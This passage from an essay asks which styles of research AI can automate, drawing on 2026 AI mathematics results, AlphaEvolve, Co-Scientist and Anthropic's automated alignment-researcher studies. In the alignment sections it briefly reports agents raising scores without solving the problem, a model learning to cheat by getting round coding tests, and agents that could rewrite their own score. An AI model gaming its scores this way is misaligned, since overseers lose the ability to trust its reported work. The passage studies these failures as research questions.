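Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel’s Ontological Argument* that nobody had noticed this inconsistency since the manuscript appeared in the early 1970s. The theorem prover Leo-II found it automatically in 2013. People then took a long time to understand and verify the prover's output, and that work produced the short version above. *A (Simplified) Supreme Being Necessarily Exists, says the Computer* (2020) notes that Scott had repaired the flaw without knowing it was there.

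The machine derived consequences, and did this better than expert readers had in forty years. People chose the logic, designed the translation, interpreted the refutation and decided to keep Scott's definition.

They also had to interpret a second problem. Scott's version is consistent, but it implies that everything true is necessarily true. Suppose it is raining. Then a God-like being has the property of existing while it rains. Being God-like is that being's essence, so it necessarily implies this property as well. A God-like being necessarily exists, so it necessarily rains. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel derived this "modal collapse" by hand in the 1980s, and provers later confirmed it. A prover can't determine whether the result refutes the argument or is a surprising truth about a world with a God in it.

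Benzmüller then used provers to explore simpler variants that avoid modal collapse. He wrote in *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, an informal overview, that theologians and philosophers now need to investigate these variants. *Demodalising Gödel's God* (2026) still revisited modal collapse thirteen years after the first formalisation. So formalising the argument automated part of the philosophy very well, but it didn't settle whether anyone should believe the premises.

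### What AI proved in 2026

The provers of 2013 were specialised programs that worked on short arguments. In 2026, general language models began to solve famous mathematical problems, often with proofs well over a hundred pages long.

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of its model Astra. The computation to find all ten would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's prices for an existing model. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean.

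On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. It had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, by the estimate in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, summed it up as follows:

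| Measure | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Problems with a result, out of about 4,000 posed | 372 (9%) |
| Of these, fully solved | 63% |
| Of these, solved in special cases | 27% |
| Of these, settled by a counterexample | 78 (21%) |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Proofs withdrawn | 3 |
| Proofs that needed repairs | 14 |

At a success rate of 9%, mathematicians who spent a day reading each attempt would need about eleven days to find one result. If a machine can recognise the failed attempts, however, those attempts use only computing time, and here the model could at least attempt a Lean proof of whatever it found. More than half the results had no complete Lean proof at that point, so people still had many to check.

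Only about a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples. This share matters for comparing styles because refuting a general claim takes just one object that breaks it, which a program can often find by searching against a fixed measure. A proof of a general claim has to cover every case, and is much closer to framework-driven elaboration. If nearly all the results had been counterexamples, they would have been weak evidence about whether AI can build on a framework.

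A wider count in djbinder's blog post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. So AI doesn't seem to rely on counterexamples any more than people do.

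A shared framework makes results easy to compare, which would be harder with two rival essays on what makes something an agent. Two proofs from November, about the determinant and the permanent, are an example. These are similar-looking formulas that each turn a square table of numbers into a single number. The 
determinant of an *n* × *n* table can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only like a power of *n*. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that this is not true of the permanent. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Anthropic released a proof on 23 November and OpenAI released another later the same day. Leaving constants aside, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least exp((log *n*)^(4/3)) operations, and OpenAI's shows that it needs at least exp((log *n*)^(5/4)). Any fixed power *n*^*k* equals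 exp(*k* log *n*), so both bounds eventually overtake every power. Anthropic's bound is stronger because 4/3 is larger than 5/4.

A few days before, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used the company's internal models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which bears on how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the proof's length as 17.4 million lines of Lean. Nobody is going to read all of that, but a person can know that the hypothesis is true by reading the formal statement of the theorem and trusting the proof checker with the rest.

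*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) describes the reverse of Tao's picture, in which people have the ideas and AI does the drudgery. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song gave a method for finding one that makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the network. Finding such a method had been an open problem for decades. In a passage that Aaronson quoted, they reported that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the proof, simplified it and made it clearer.

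The originality of such ideas is harder to judge. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be more different. He called the solutions deeply creative. They look like skilled reuse of existing tools, which is also how mathematicians often work. Another October paper proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and Leech and colleagues quote a verdict of "nothing much" on its originality. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together.

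The October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems stranger. The conjecture implies that many optimization problems are hard even to solve approximately, and Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards proving it for much of her career. Her first reactions, quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), were that the paper was almost unreadable without AI help and that the proof relied on a bizarre, completely new code (a way of representing data with built-in redundancy). So a model working on a fixed question can invent a concept if the proof needs one. This strengthens the case, because a framework leaves more room for invention than the word "elaboration" suggests.

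### Agent foundations

Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, is the part of alignment research that most resembles the mathematics above. Its frameworks have the features that make mathematics easy to automate, and finite factored sets are a good example. But we can learn little about AI's progress in this area from counts of solved problems, and a ranking by mentions in papers would miss nearly everything in so small a field.

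Garrabrant's definitions are concrete enough for a program to list every factorization of a small set. A set of four outcomes has four, counting the one with a single factor, and a set of eight has 1,681. A system could therefore test a conjecture on all small examples before trying to prove it. It could also state the definitions in Lean and use Lean to check its proofs.

However, the proofs would leave open which factors to use, and in the example of the two coin tosses, that choice can reverse the order in time. With the factors "first coin" and "second coin", the second coin comes before the question of whether the coins match. But "first coin" and "do they match?" are also a valid pair of factors, because the two answers together determine the outcome. With this pair, the history of the second coin contains both factors, so the second coin comes after the match, even though the four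 possible outcomes are the same.

We can sometimes use probabilities to decide between the two choices, because the framework requires different factors to be independent. Suppose the second coin lands heads 70% of the time. Then the coins match 70% of the time when the first coin shows heads, but only 30% when it shows tails. So "first coin" and "do they match?" are not independent, which rules out the second choice. If the second coin is fair, the coins match half the time either way, and both choices fit.

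An AI system could prove all this from the definitions, and no doubt much more. But the proofs can't show that the resulting order is what anyone means by time. For a pair of fair coins, the framework allows an order in which the match comes before one of the tosses. A defender could say that the data don't settle the order in that case and that fair coins are a rare coincidence, while a critic could say that the definition misses something, because people who watched the coins fall know the order anyway. People need to have this argument before they rely on the framework to say what an AI system's decision depended on.

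### A valid proof and a good definition

The same gap appears in the rest of the evidence. In mathematics it is easy to overlook because people closed it long ago. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, Subhash Khot formulated the Unique Games Conjecture, and Valiant defined the two classes of formulas that the labs separated in November. Even ordinary open problems often need work before a machine can attempt them. Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some of them ambiguous. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects them, worked out the most sensible version of each.

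Sometimes this preparation is nearly all of the achievement. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) calls his second-best theorem "shockingly easy to prove". Once the preliminaries are right, the proof takes a few pages. A model given those preliminaries could presumably produce the proof in minutes, and anyone counting automated theorems would credit the model with the result.

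Some people close to the technology also think the hard part comes before the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post (2026) in June that he tackles a problem as part of a broader program, and that models "don't have broader agendas". According to a summary by Anthropic (2026), the mathematicians behind First Proof, a test made from unpublished research problems, think that most modern research consists of finding out what the question is. These remarks predate the autumn's results, which may have changed what Bubeck and the mathematicians would say about proofs, but people still posed the questions.

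The formal statement of a result may differ from the problem mathematicians had in mind, and the problem itself may rest on definitions that miss the intended notion. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. Checking this is manageable for a classic problem. Although the paper on the weaker Riemann result has 199 pages, the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard definition from Lean's mathematical library, which leaves little room for a mismatch. That definition is also unlikely to miss the intended notion, since mathematicians have used the same function for more than 150 years.

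In conceptual research, the second gap is most of the problem. No library has an agreed definition of "positive property" or "agent", so a proof about either can be as sound as one about prime numbers without showing anything about God or AI.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, raise a broader objection. With Alan Perlis, they had argued in 1979 that mathematicians accept a theorem only after people have read it, criticised it, generalised it and made it part of their working knowledge. They see OpenAI's release as pollution that wastes limited human attention, and "specification" is one of the three flaws they find in automated proof. Their objection is a weak reason to doubt the theorems, at least those with Lean proofs. It is more convincing as a point about understanding, and Moshkovitz's struggle with the Unique Games paper supports it. It should also apply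 more strongly to conceptual research than to mathematics, because the only way to test conceptual research is for people to read and criticise it.

A fluent system may also extend a bad framework as readily as a good one. Gödel's original axioms are an extreme case because they are inconsistent. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a system asked to prove from those axioms that God exists would succeed, as would one asked to prove the opposite. A bad but consistent framework would not have such an obvious flaw, and AI could add hundreds of valid results to it. Those results would probably make its assumptions harder for readers to notice, a problem Shimi already saw with mosaics.

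Errors also spread when later results depend on earlier ones. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew its three October manuscripts because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. The pieces of a mosaic are therefore less separable than they look. But the dependence was explicit, so OpenAI could say within a day which papers were affected. If someone found a similar mistake in an early post of a palimpsest, establishing what it affected might take months of argument.

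Defenders of framework-driven work could reply that fast elaboration produces a framework's bad consequences along with its good ones, so it should expose a bad framework sooner. People missed the contradiction in Gödel's axioms for decades, but an automated prover found it almost as soon as it was applied to them. If a researcher in agent foundations could get the first thousand consequences of a new definition overnight, she might abandon it the next morning instead of after three years of proving theorems. So automating mosaics would also speed up the palimpsests that come before them.

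How well this works depends on what is wrong with the framework. A machine can detect a contradiction without help. It can also derive an unwelcome consequence, such as modal collapse, but a person has to notice it among the harmless ones and judge it unwelcome. The reversed order of the coin tosses takes two lines to derive, but it would be easy to miss in a list of a thousand theorems. A framework can also be about the wrong thing, even if it is consistent and has no odd consequences. A definition of safety that covers only what an AI system does during testing might support many true theorems, none of them about what the system does afterwards.

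## The case that iterative exploration is easier to automate

Someone who fixes a framework early can spend years proving theorems about the wrong thing. Iterative exploration carries less of that risk because the explorer can drop a bad question after any attempt. But it is slow, which is why Galenson's experimental innovators peaked late. AI could remove this disadvantage, since a language model can make hundreds of attempts in a weekend and a laboratory can run many copies at once to explore different directions.

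Iterative exploration also needs less preparation than research that extends a set of definitions, because someone must first find definitions worth extending. Exploration can start from an intuition that fits in a sentence, and if the first attempt is bad, a second takes almost no effort.

### Generate, score and keep

In the simplest automated form of trial and error, a language model writes a candidate, a program scores it, and the model builds its next attempt from the best candidates so far. Google DeepMind's FunSearch worked this way. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) tried it on the cap set problem. The problem is to choose as many points as possible from a grid whose coordinates can only be 0, 1 or 2, with no three in a line, where lines may wrap around the edge of the grid. A two-dimensional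 grid has nine points, of which at most four can be chosen, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). An eight-dimensional grid has 6,561 points, and nobody knew the maximum.

The search went like this:

1. People wrote a scoring program and a simple procedure for building a set. The procedure adds one point at a time, always taking the allowed point with the highest priority. The language model only had to write the function that assigns the priorities.
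2. FunSearch put two of the better functions found so far into a prompt, in order of score, and the model wrote a third.
3. The scoring program ran the new function. It discarded functions that crashed or broke the rules and scored the others by the size of the set they built.
4. The new function joined the stored ones, and the cycle started again.

After about a million attempts with a fast, cheap model, FunSearch had a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Such a search easily gets stuck on variations of one decent idea, so FunSearch kept several separate populations of functions, called islands. It periodically emptied the worst half of the islands and restarted each with a good function from one of the remaining islands.

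Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite whole files of code instead of one short function, and it needs thousands of attempts instead of millions. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of more than 50 open mathematical problems and improved on it in another 20%.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, then tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They mostly had it evolve programs that search for a solution, rather than programs that output one directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, so one slow call to a language model could lead to millions of fast attempts. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, and for one problem the model calls needed to beat the published record cost a few dollars.

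Two of their observations support the case for exploration. Searches that used only the best model sometimes did worse than searches that occasionally used a cheaper one as well, probably because the weaker model's ideas added variety. Very little guidance could also help a lot. On one geometric problem, AlphaEvolve kept finding constructions worse than the best known. After the researchers told it what size was possible, without saying how to reach it, it found several different constructions of that size.

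By the following year, engineers at Google were using the system routinely. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system found better rules for managing a computer's cache in two days, work that had previously taken people months.

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both search against a fixed measure, as Eurisko did when it designed fleets of spaceships. Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve strongest where a smooth score lets the search improve in small steps. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need "genuinely new, deep insights". AlphaEvolve's success is good evidence that trial and error is easy to automate, but conceptual research seldom has a program that can score its results.

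### Ranking hypotheses by debate

Google's Co-Scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, uses arguments instead of a scoring program to judge hypotheses. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language. One agent then proposes hypotheses, another reviews them against the literature, and a third runs a tournament of simulated debates between pairs of hypotheses. Other agents group similar ideas, revise the leading ones and summarise the debates, and the revised hypotheses enter the tournament again.

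The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A win raises a hypothesis's rating and a loss lowers it, and the change is larger if the result was unexpected. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 200 points means the higher-rated side should win about 76% of the time.

Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as Co-Scientist used more computing time. This is weaker evidence than a larger cap set, because models from the same family wrote the hypotheses and judged the debates, and Gottweis and colleagues point out that the rating does not rest on independent ground truth. They also asked experts to rank the outputs of four AI systems on 11 goals, with 1 as the best rank. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give an average of 2.5.

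Laboratory experiments provided a better test. Oncologists reviewed the system's 30 top-ranked proposals for using existing drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, and the team tested five. Three of them inhibited cancer cells. The team then asked the system for drugs with no earlier evidence against this cancer and tested three. One, KIRA6, had a clear effect. It was 18 times as potent against one line of leukaemia cells as against non-cancerous control cells, though two of the other leukaemia lines were less sensitive to it than the controls.

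In a third test, Co-Scientist took two days to propose an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The explanation matched a finding that another group had made in the laboratory but not yet published.

Co-Scientist brings iterative exploration closer to conceptual research, because it relies on argument instead of measurement during the search. But people chose which proposals to test, and an experiment could still show whether a drug worked. When *Nature* published the paper in May 2026, Nature Asia reported that Co-Scientist's developers expected a scientist always to be involved.

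### Nine agents and one alignment problem

In April 2026, researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic applied automated trial and error to AI alignment. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weaker model represents people who will one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

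They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR. Let *W* be the weak teacher's accuracy, *C* the accuracy of the strong model after training on correct answers, and *S* its accuracy after training with only the weak teacher's help. Then

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*).

A PGR of 0 means the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with good teaching. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means 64.6% accuracy and a PGR of 0.97 means 79.4%.

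The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. They then started nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace, some code to build on, and access to a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared results and code with each other. Within five days they reached a PGR of 0.97. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

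Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the strong model first on the examples the teacher was most confident about, then more gently on all of them, and achieved a PGR of 0.68. Another kept only the examples where the teacher's label fitted how the strong model internally grouped similar texts. It scored 0.75, and Wen and colleagues described it as "alien".

The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 probably overstates the agents' advantage. The two people were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked far more hours. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, and with enough submissions some methods would score well partly by luck. The agents sometimes raised the score without solving the problem, though the researchers disqualified the cases they detected.

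Tests on other tasks give a better idea of what the agents had found. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

A trial at production scale failed. Wen and colleagues used Anthropic's training systems to apply one of the better methods, which had scored 0.78, to Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. The method uses the strong model's leanings to correct the teacher's labels, and on the production data those leanings were too weak to help. The researchers suspected that they had not elicited those leanings well enough. They also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the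 agents worked with.

### Working without a plan

How the agents worked is at least as relevant to the two styles as their score. During development, Wen and colleagues gave them a fixed workflow: propose ideas, make a plan, write the code, run a quick test, run the full training, analyse the results and repeat. The agents did worse with this workflow than with none. It led them into full training even when an idea depended on an untested assumption, whereas agents without it first tested the assumption with a small experiment and continued only if it held.

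Having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before the work began also failed, and made progress much worse. Most of the ideas clustered around a few approaches, and many that looked sound did not work. Agents that chose their ideas as they went could change course after the first bad result.

A third comparison was with evolutionary search methods such as FunSearch, which use only an idea's score. If training fails because of a badly chosen setting, such a search may drop the whole approach. An agent can read the training records, find the fault and rerun the experiment, so the failed attempt becomes useful, as failed attempts did in Shimi's abandoned projects. The agents also record their dead ends by default, whereas human researchers usually publish only what worked.

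These comparisons come from development runs, which Wen and colleagues did not repeat at full scale. They are still the best evidence here for iterative exploration, because they compare planning with adapting on the same problem with the same kind of agent. In each comparison, the version with less planning did better.

The agents needed help coming up with varied ideas. In the main experiment, each agent started from a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools to examine the model's internals or giving training examples different weights. A second team of nine, which got no directions, soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, although it still reached almost three times the human baseline.

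The researchers tracked this convergence by sorting every idea into one of eleven families and calculating the Shannon entropy of the distribution. The entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of agents working on family *i*. Nine agents in nine different families give 3.17 bits. If six of them move to self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers, and the other three stay in separate families, the entropy falls to 1.45 bits. It reaches 0 when all nine work on the same family. Entropy collapsed quickly in the team without directions but not in the team with them.

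### Ten alignment failures

A second study from the same programme, in August 2026, used more problems and a larger human comparison. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents retrain small language models to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattering agreement with the user (sycophancy), and obeying disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks).

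For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. A method's score was based on how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed, taking the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 90% of the gap on one and 10% on the other would score 30%, not the 50% that an ordinary average would give. A method scored zero if there was any benchmark it didn't improve. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

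The agents improved the score on all ten failures. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

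Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and so benefits from luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's abilities scored above zero, though some might have if the researchers had been able to adjust a few settings. The researchers also may not have been the strongest in the field.

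The best human ideas may not have been far behind the agents'. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the human proposals on average closed 20% of the distance and the agents' methods closed 85%. But the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal, and the two shared the core idea of training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure.

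So the experiment mostly compared planning once with trying many times. On the four failures where a valid human idea scored above zero, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat its score. An agent's first idea was therefore probably no better than a good researcher's, and its advantage came from later attempts. This supports the view that exploration is easier to automate, although people would presumably have improved too if they had been able to iterate.

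Agents also did better on a production model than they had in April. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had received little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent searched on the production model instead of transferring a method from a small one, which may explain much of the improvement since April.

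### Do starting directions help?

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents benefit from human guidance. They compared 30 runs that each started from one human idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. In the guided runs, the agents had to implement the idea faithfully first, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. Both groups reached similar scores.

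The researchers then tested the effect of variety within a team. On jailbreaks, they compared teams with no human idea, teams that shared one, and teams in which each of the five agents got a different one, with seven runs of each kind. The teams without human ideas did slightly better, but the difference was within the noise.

This seems to contradict the April result, where different starting directions helped a lot. The two studies differ in several ways, however:

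| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What each agent received | A vague direction | A complete human proposal |
| What happened to variety | It lasted | It disappeared within about 20 methods |
| Known solutions | Earlier methods worked poorly | The literature had usable methods |
| Runs compared | One team of each kind | 30 runs of each kind, then seven teams of each kind |

The second row probably matters most. In August, the teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits of entropy, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared an idea. By the second half of the runs, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, out of a possible 3. The agents could see each other's results and switch to whichever idea was leading, so the different starting points hardly affected the later search. The experiment shows that brief variety doesn't help, but not whether lasting variety would.

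Convergence also did less harm in August. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used one published technique, and it worked. In April, the obvious approaches were the ones that had left the human baseline at 0.23, so converging on them hurt a team more. The form of the guidance may also matter, since the April agents did badly too when they received specific ideas instead of vague directions.

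The simplest explanation is that assigned directions help when the familiar approaches are poor and the agents stick to their directions for long enough. If so, assigned directions should matter more in conceptual research than in the August study, because conceptual problems rarely have a published method that works. But the April result comes from only one team of each kind, so part of the difference could be luck.

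Neither result shows that human ideas are useless. All the August agents began by reading a survey of methods that people had invented and published. The 30 proposals added little to that survey, perhaps because the people who wrote them had read the same papers.

### Who revises the question?

A serious weakness in the case for iterative exploration is that neither Anthropic study let the agents change the research question. The agents could change their method, and sometimes did so radically. On jailbreaks, they switched to a different kind of training halfway through when it performed better. But they could not decide that PGR was a poor measure of supervision, or that sycophancy was the wrong thing to worry about. Both studies tested search against a fixed measure, so they provide little evidence about research that revises its own aims.

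An extra experiment by Chen and colleagues shows why this matters. They had a team of agents work on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes, and scored their work on a single benchmark. The best method closed 70.9% of the distance on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the figures were 2.0% and −11.9%, so the model had become worse on the second. A researcher who saw those results would probably change the measure, but the agents had only the first score, by which the work was going well.

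Wen and colleagues divide the work in much the same way. They want to give agents well-specified problems so that people can spend more time on the vaguer, riskier ones that most need human judgement. They expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing good measures. That would leave people with a large part of iterative exploration.

Mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve already divide the work this way. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 of them through more than 2,300 experiments over three months. AlphaEvolve cannot change its scoring program during a run, so the mathematicians watched the results, found out what they had failed to specify, and started again with a different scoring program or problem statement.

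In one exchange, a mathematician wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few planes as possible. The search had stalled because most changes to a candidate left the number of planes the same. The mathematician considered giving credit for cutting most of the edges, but worried that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a heavy penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search pass through incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones. Choosing this penalty required understanding what the mathematician cared about, which was not yet in the score.

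Defenders of the case can reply that AI was already helping with this part too. One assistant drafted the problem statement and the scoring program, and another looked for loopholes in them. One mathematician chose to spend little time planning because it seemed easier to correct the assistant's guesses. Another said that starting was now so easy that any passing idea was worth a try. If this is typical, AI makes human palimpsests much faster to write, even where it cannot write them alone. That speedup was the aim of Shimi's open problem.

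They can also say that nobody gave the agents a chance to revise the question, and so the studies don't show that models are unable to do it well. The researchers had a good reason to keep the score fixed, since an agent that can rewrite its own score can raise it by making the problem easier. But that risk also makes revising questions hard to automate. When Christiano changed his proposal, he could ask whether the new version served the original intuition better. An agent that changes its question needs a similar standard outside the score, and neither study provided one.

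### Taste or just diversity

Researchers often say that AI systems lack research taste, meaning a sense of which ideas are likely to work. Wen and colleagues answer that if only results matter, "it's debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". A crude idea may outperform an elegant one, and an agent can try both. Anthropic adds that running enough cheap experiments might uncover what a researcher with very good taste would have found.

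An agent could make up for a low success rate by making more attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A researcher whose ideas work 20% of the time has an 89% chance of success after ten attempts. An agent whose ideas work only 2% of the time needs about 110 attempts for the same chance. At $22 an hour, the agent may well be cheaper.

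The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If all 110 are versions of the same idea, they may succeed or fail together, and the extra attempts add little. A large number of attempts can therefore replace taste only if the ideas are diverse. The calculation also assumes that successes are easy to recognise, as they were here because a server returned a score.

The August results complicate the reply because Chen and colleagues found no link, across the ten failures, between how broadly the agents explored and how well they did. The score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run, while the search was still fairly diverse, but early gains are usually the easiest anyway.

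Chen and colleagues also forced two teams to be more original by rejecting any proposal that a model did not rate as surprising enough. These teams did as well as or better than the others on the measure they optimised. An independent audit found that the more novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Agents can evidently produce less familiar ideas when required to, but the ideas are not reliably better.

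In August, the literature may have replaced taste. The agents mostly took a technique that researchers already favoured and improved it over many attempts. In a test on sycophancy without internet access, agents with the literature survey closed 29.4% of the distance, and agents without it closed 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance. If it is real, the agents were relying on the judgement of the people who wrote and cited the surveyed papers. Agents working on a new conceptual problem would have fewer such papers to rely on.

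Even where trying diverse methods can replace taste in choosing among them, choosing a problem still takes taste. Anthropic picked weak-to-strong supervision because it has a single objective measure of success, which makes it unusually well suited to automation. People also chose the ten failures and inspected the benchmarks before the agents started. Neither study tested whether agents could have made those choices through a large number of attempts.

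## The case that checkability decides, not style

In 2026, AI systems did well at proving theorems inside fixed frameworks and at improving training methods by trial and error. The two kinds of work differ greatly in style, but in both, software could separate most of the good results from the bad ones. So style may matter less than checkability, meaning how easily and reliably people can find out whether a result is right. If so, AI would take over research that is easy to check and struggle with the rest, whether the work starts from a framework or from a vague intuition.

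Carlsmith argued for something close to this in his 2025 essay on automating alignment research. He compared parts of alignment research and did not discuss mosaics or palimpsests, but his argument is easy to apply to them.

### What an evaluator has to go on

Carlsmith's three kinds of research differ in what evaluators can use to judge the results. In the first, which he calls "number go up", they can use a metric. Research on making AI more capable has many such metrics, and alignment research has some. For example, developers can measure how often a model flatters its users or cheats on coding tasks.

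Normal science has no single figure of this kind, yet scientists often agree on which work is good. Carlsmith attributes this to experiments, which keep producing data that an idea has to fit, and to formal methods, which let people check the mathematics. He counts mathematics as normal science, even without proof-checking software, because people have long been fairly good at judging whether a proof is correct.

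He supports this with fields that lack some of this help. Neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, economists often can't run controlled experiments, and some debates in theoretical physics concern ideas without testable predictions. Work in these fields seems to him harder to evaluate, as his explanation predicts, though this is not a measurement, and the complexity of brains and economies may also make work on them harder to evaluate.

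In conceptual research, evaluators think, argue and come to a view, but no later result shows whether they were right. Carlsmith, a philosopher, believes philosophy has made progress but sees far more persistent disagreement there than in the sciences. Philosophers agree fairly well on which work is top quality, even when they disagree about the answers. That helps because his target is AI research as good as that of top human experts, so evaluators only need to recognise good work, even if they don't know which answers are right. He still finds the remaining disagreement worrying.

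A good safety argument can go beyond the data without becoming philosophy, as Carlsmith pointed out in a talk at Anthropic, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* (2025). Rocket engineers, for instance, rely on a rich understanding of earlier test results when they judge a case they haven't tested.

A single work can contain some claims that are easier to check than others. Carlsmith treats relativity as checkable, but a version of Hendrik Lorentz's theory made the same predictions as Einstein's special relativity while keeping the ether, a medium that physicists thought carried light. No experiment could show that Einstein was right to drop the ether, so physicists had to judge that step by reasoning. It is therefore more accurate to assess the checkability of each claim than of a whole paper.

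### Why evaluation limits training as well as use

People who can't evaluate a kind of research will struggle to use an AI system's results or to build a system that produces good ones. In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts are scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scoring is poor, the model learns whatever raises its score. It may learn to play to the evaluators' biases or to cheat, for example by getting round the tests that its code was supposed to pass. Carlsmith adds a third failure, which he calls cluelessness, where the evaluators have no idea what to make of the output.

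Developers also improve AI systems without training directly on a score. They change the instructions or tools, look at the results and keep what helped. To do this too, they have to know whether the results got better.

Random errors in evaluation are less of a problem than shared ones. If 101 graders each pick the better of two essays 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if they all overrate confident prose, 101 graders are hardly better than one. An experiment or a proof checker can expose a bias that all the human experts share. Errors in conceptual research can be corrected only by more people thinking about the question, and they may well have the same bias.

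One commenter on the essay thought Carlsmith overstated how hard evaluation is in most fields, because failures usually show up eventually. A company that hires a bad head of marketing will notice that it has no new customers. The commenter imagined giving an AI system $100,000 and promising a reward if it turned this into $1 billion. The owner would have a year to look for fraud before paying out, and would need lawyers and accountants but no special skill at judging business plans.

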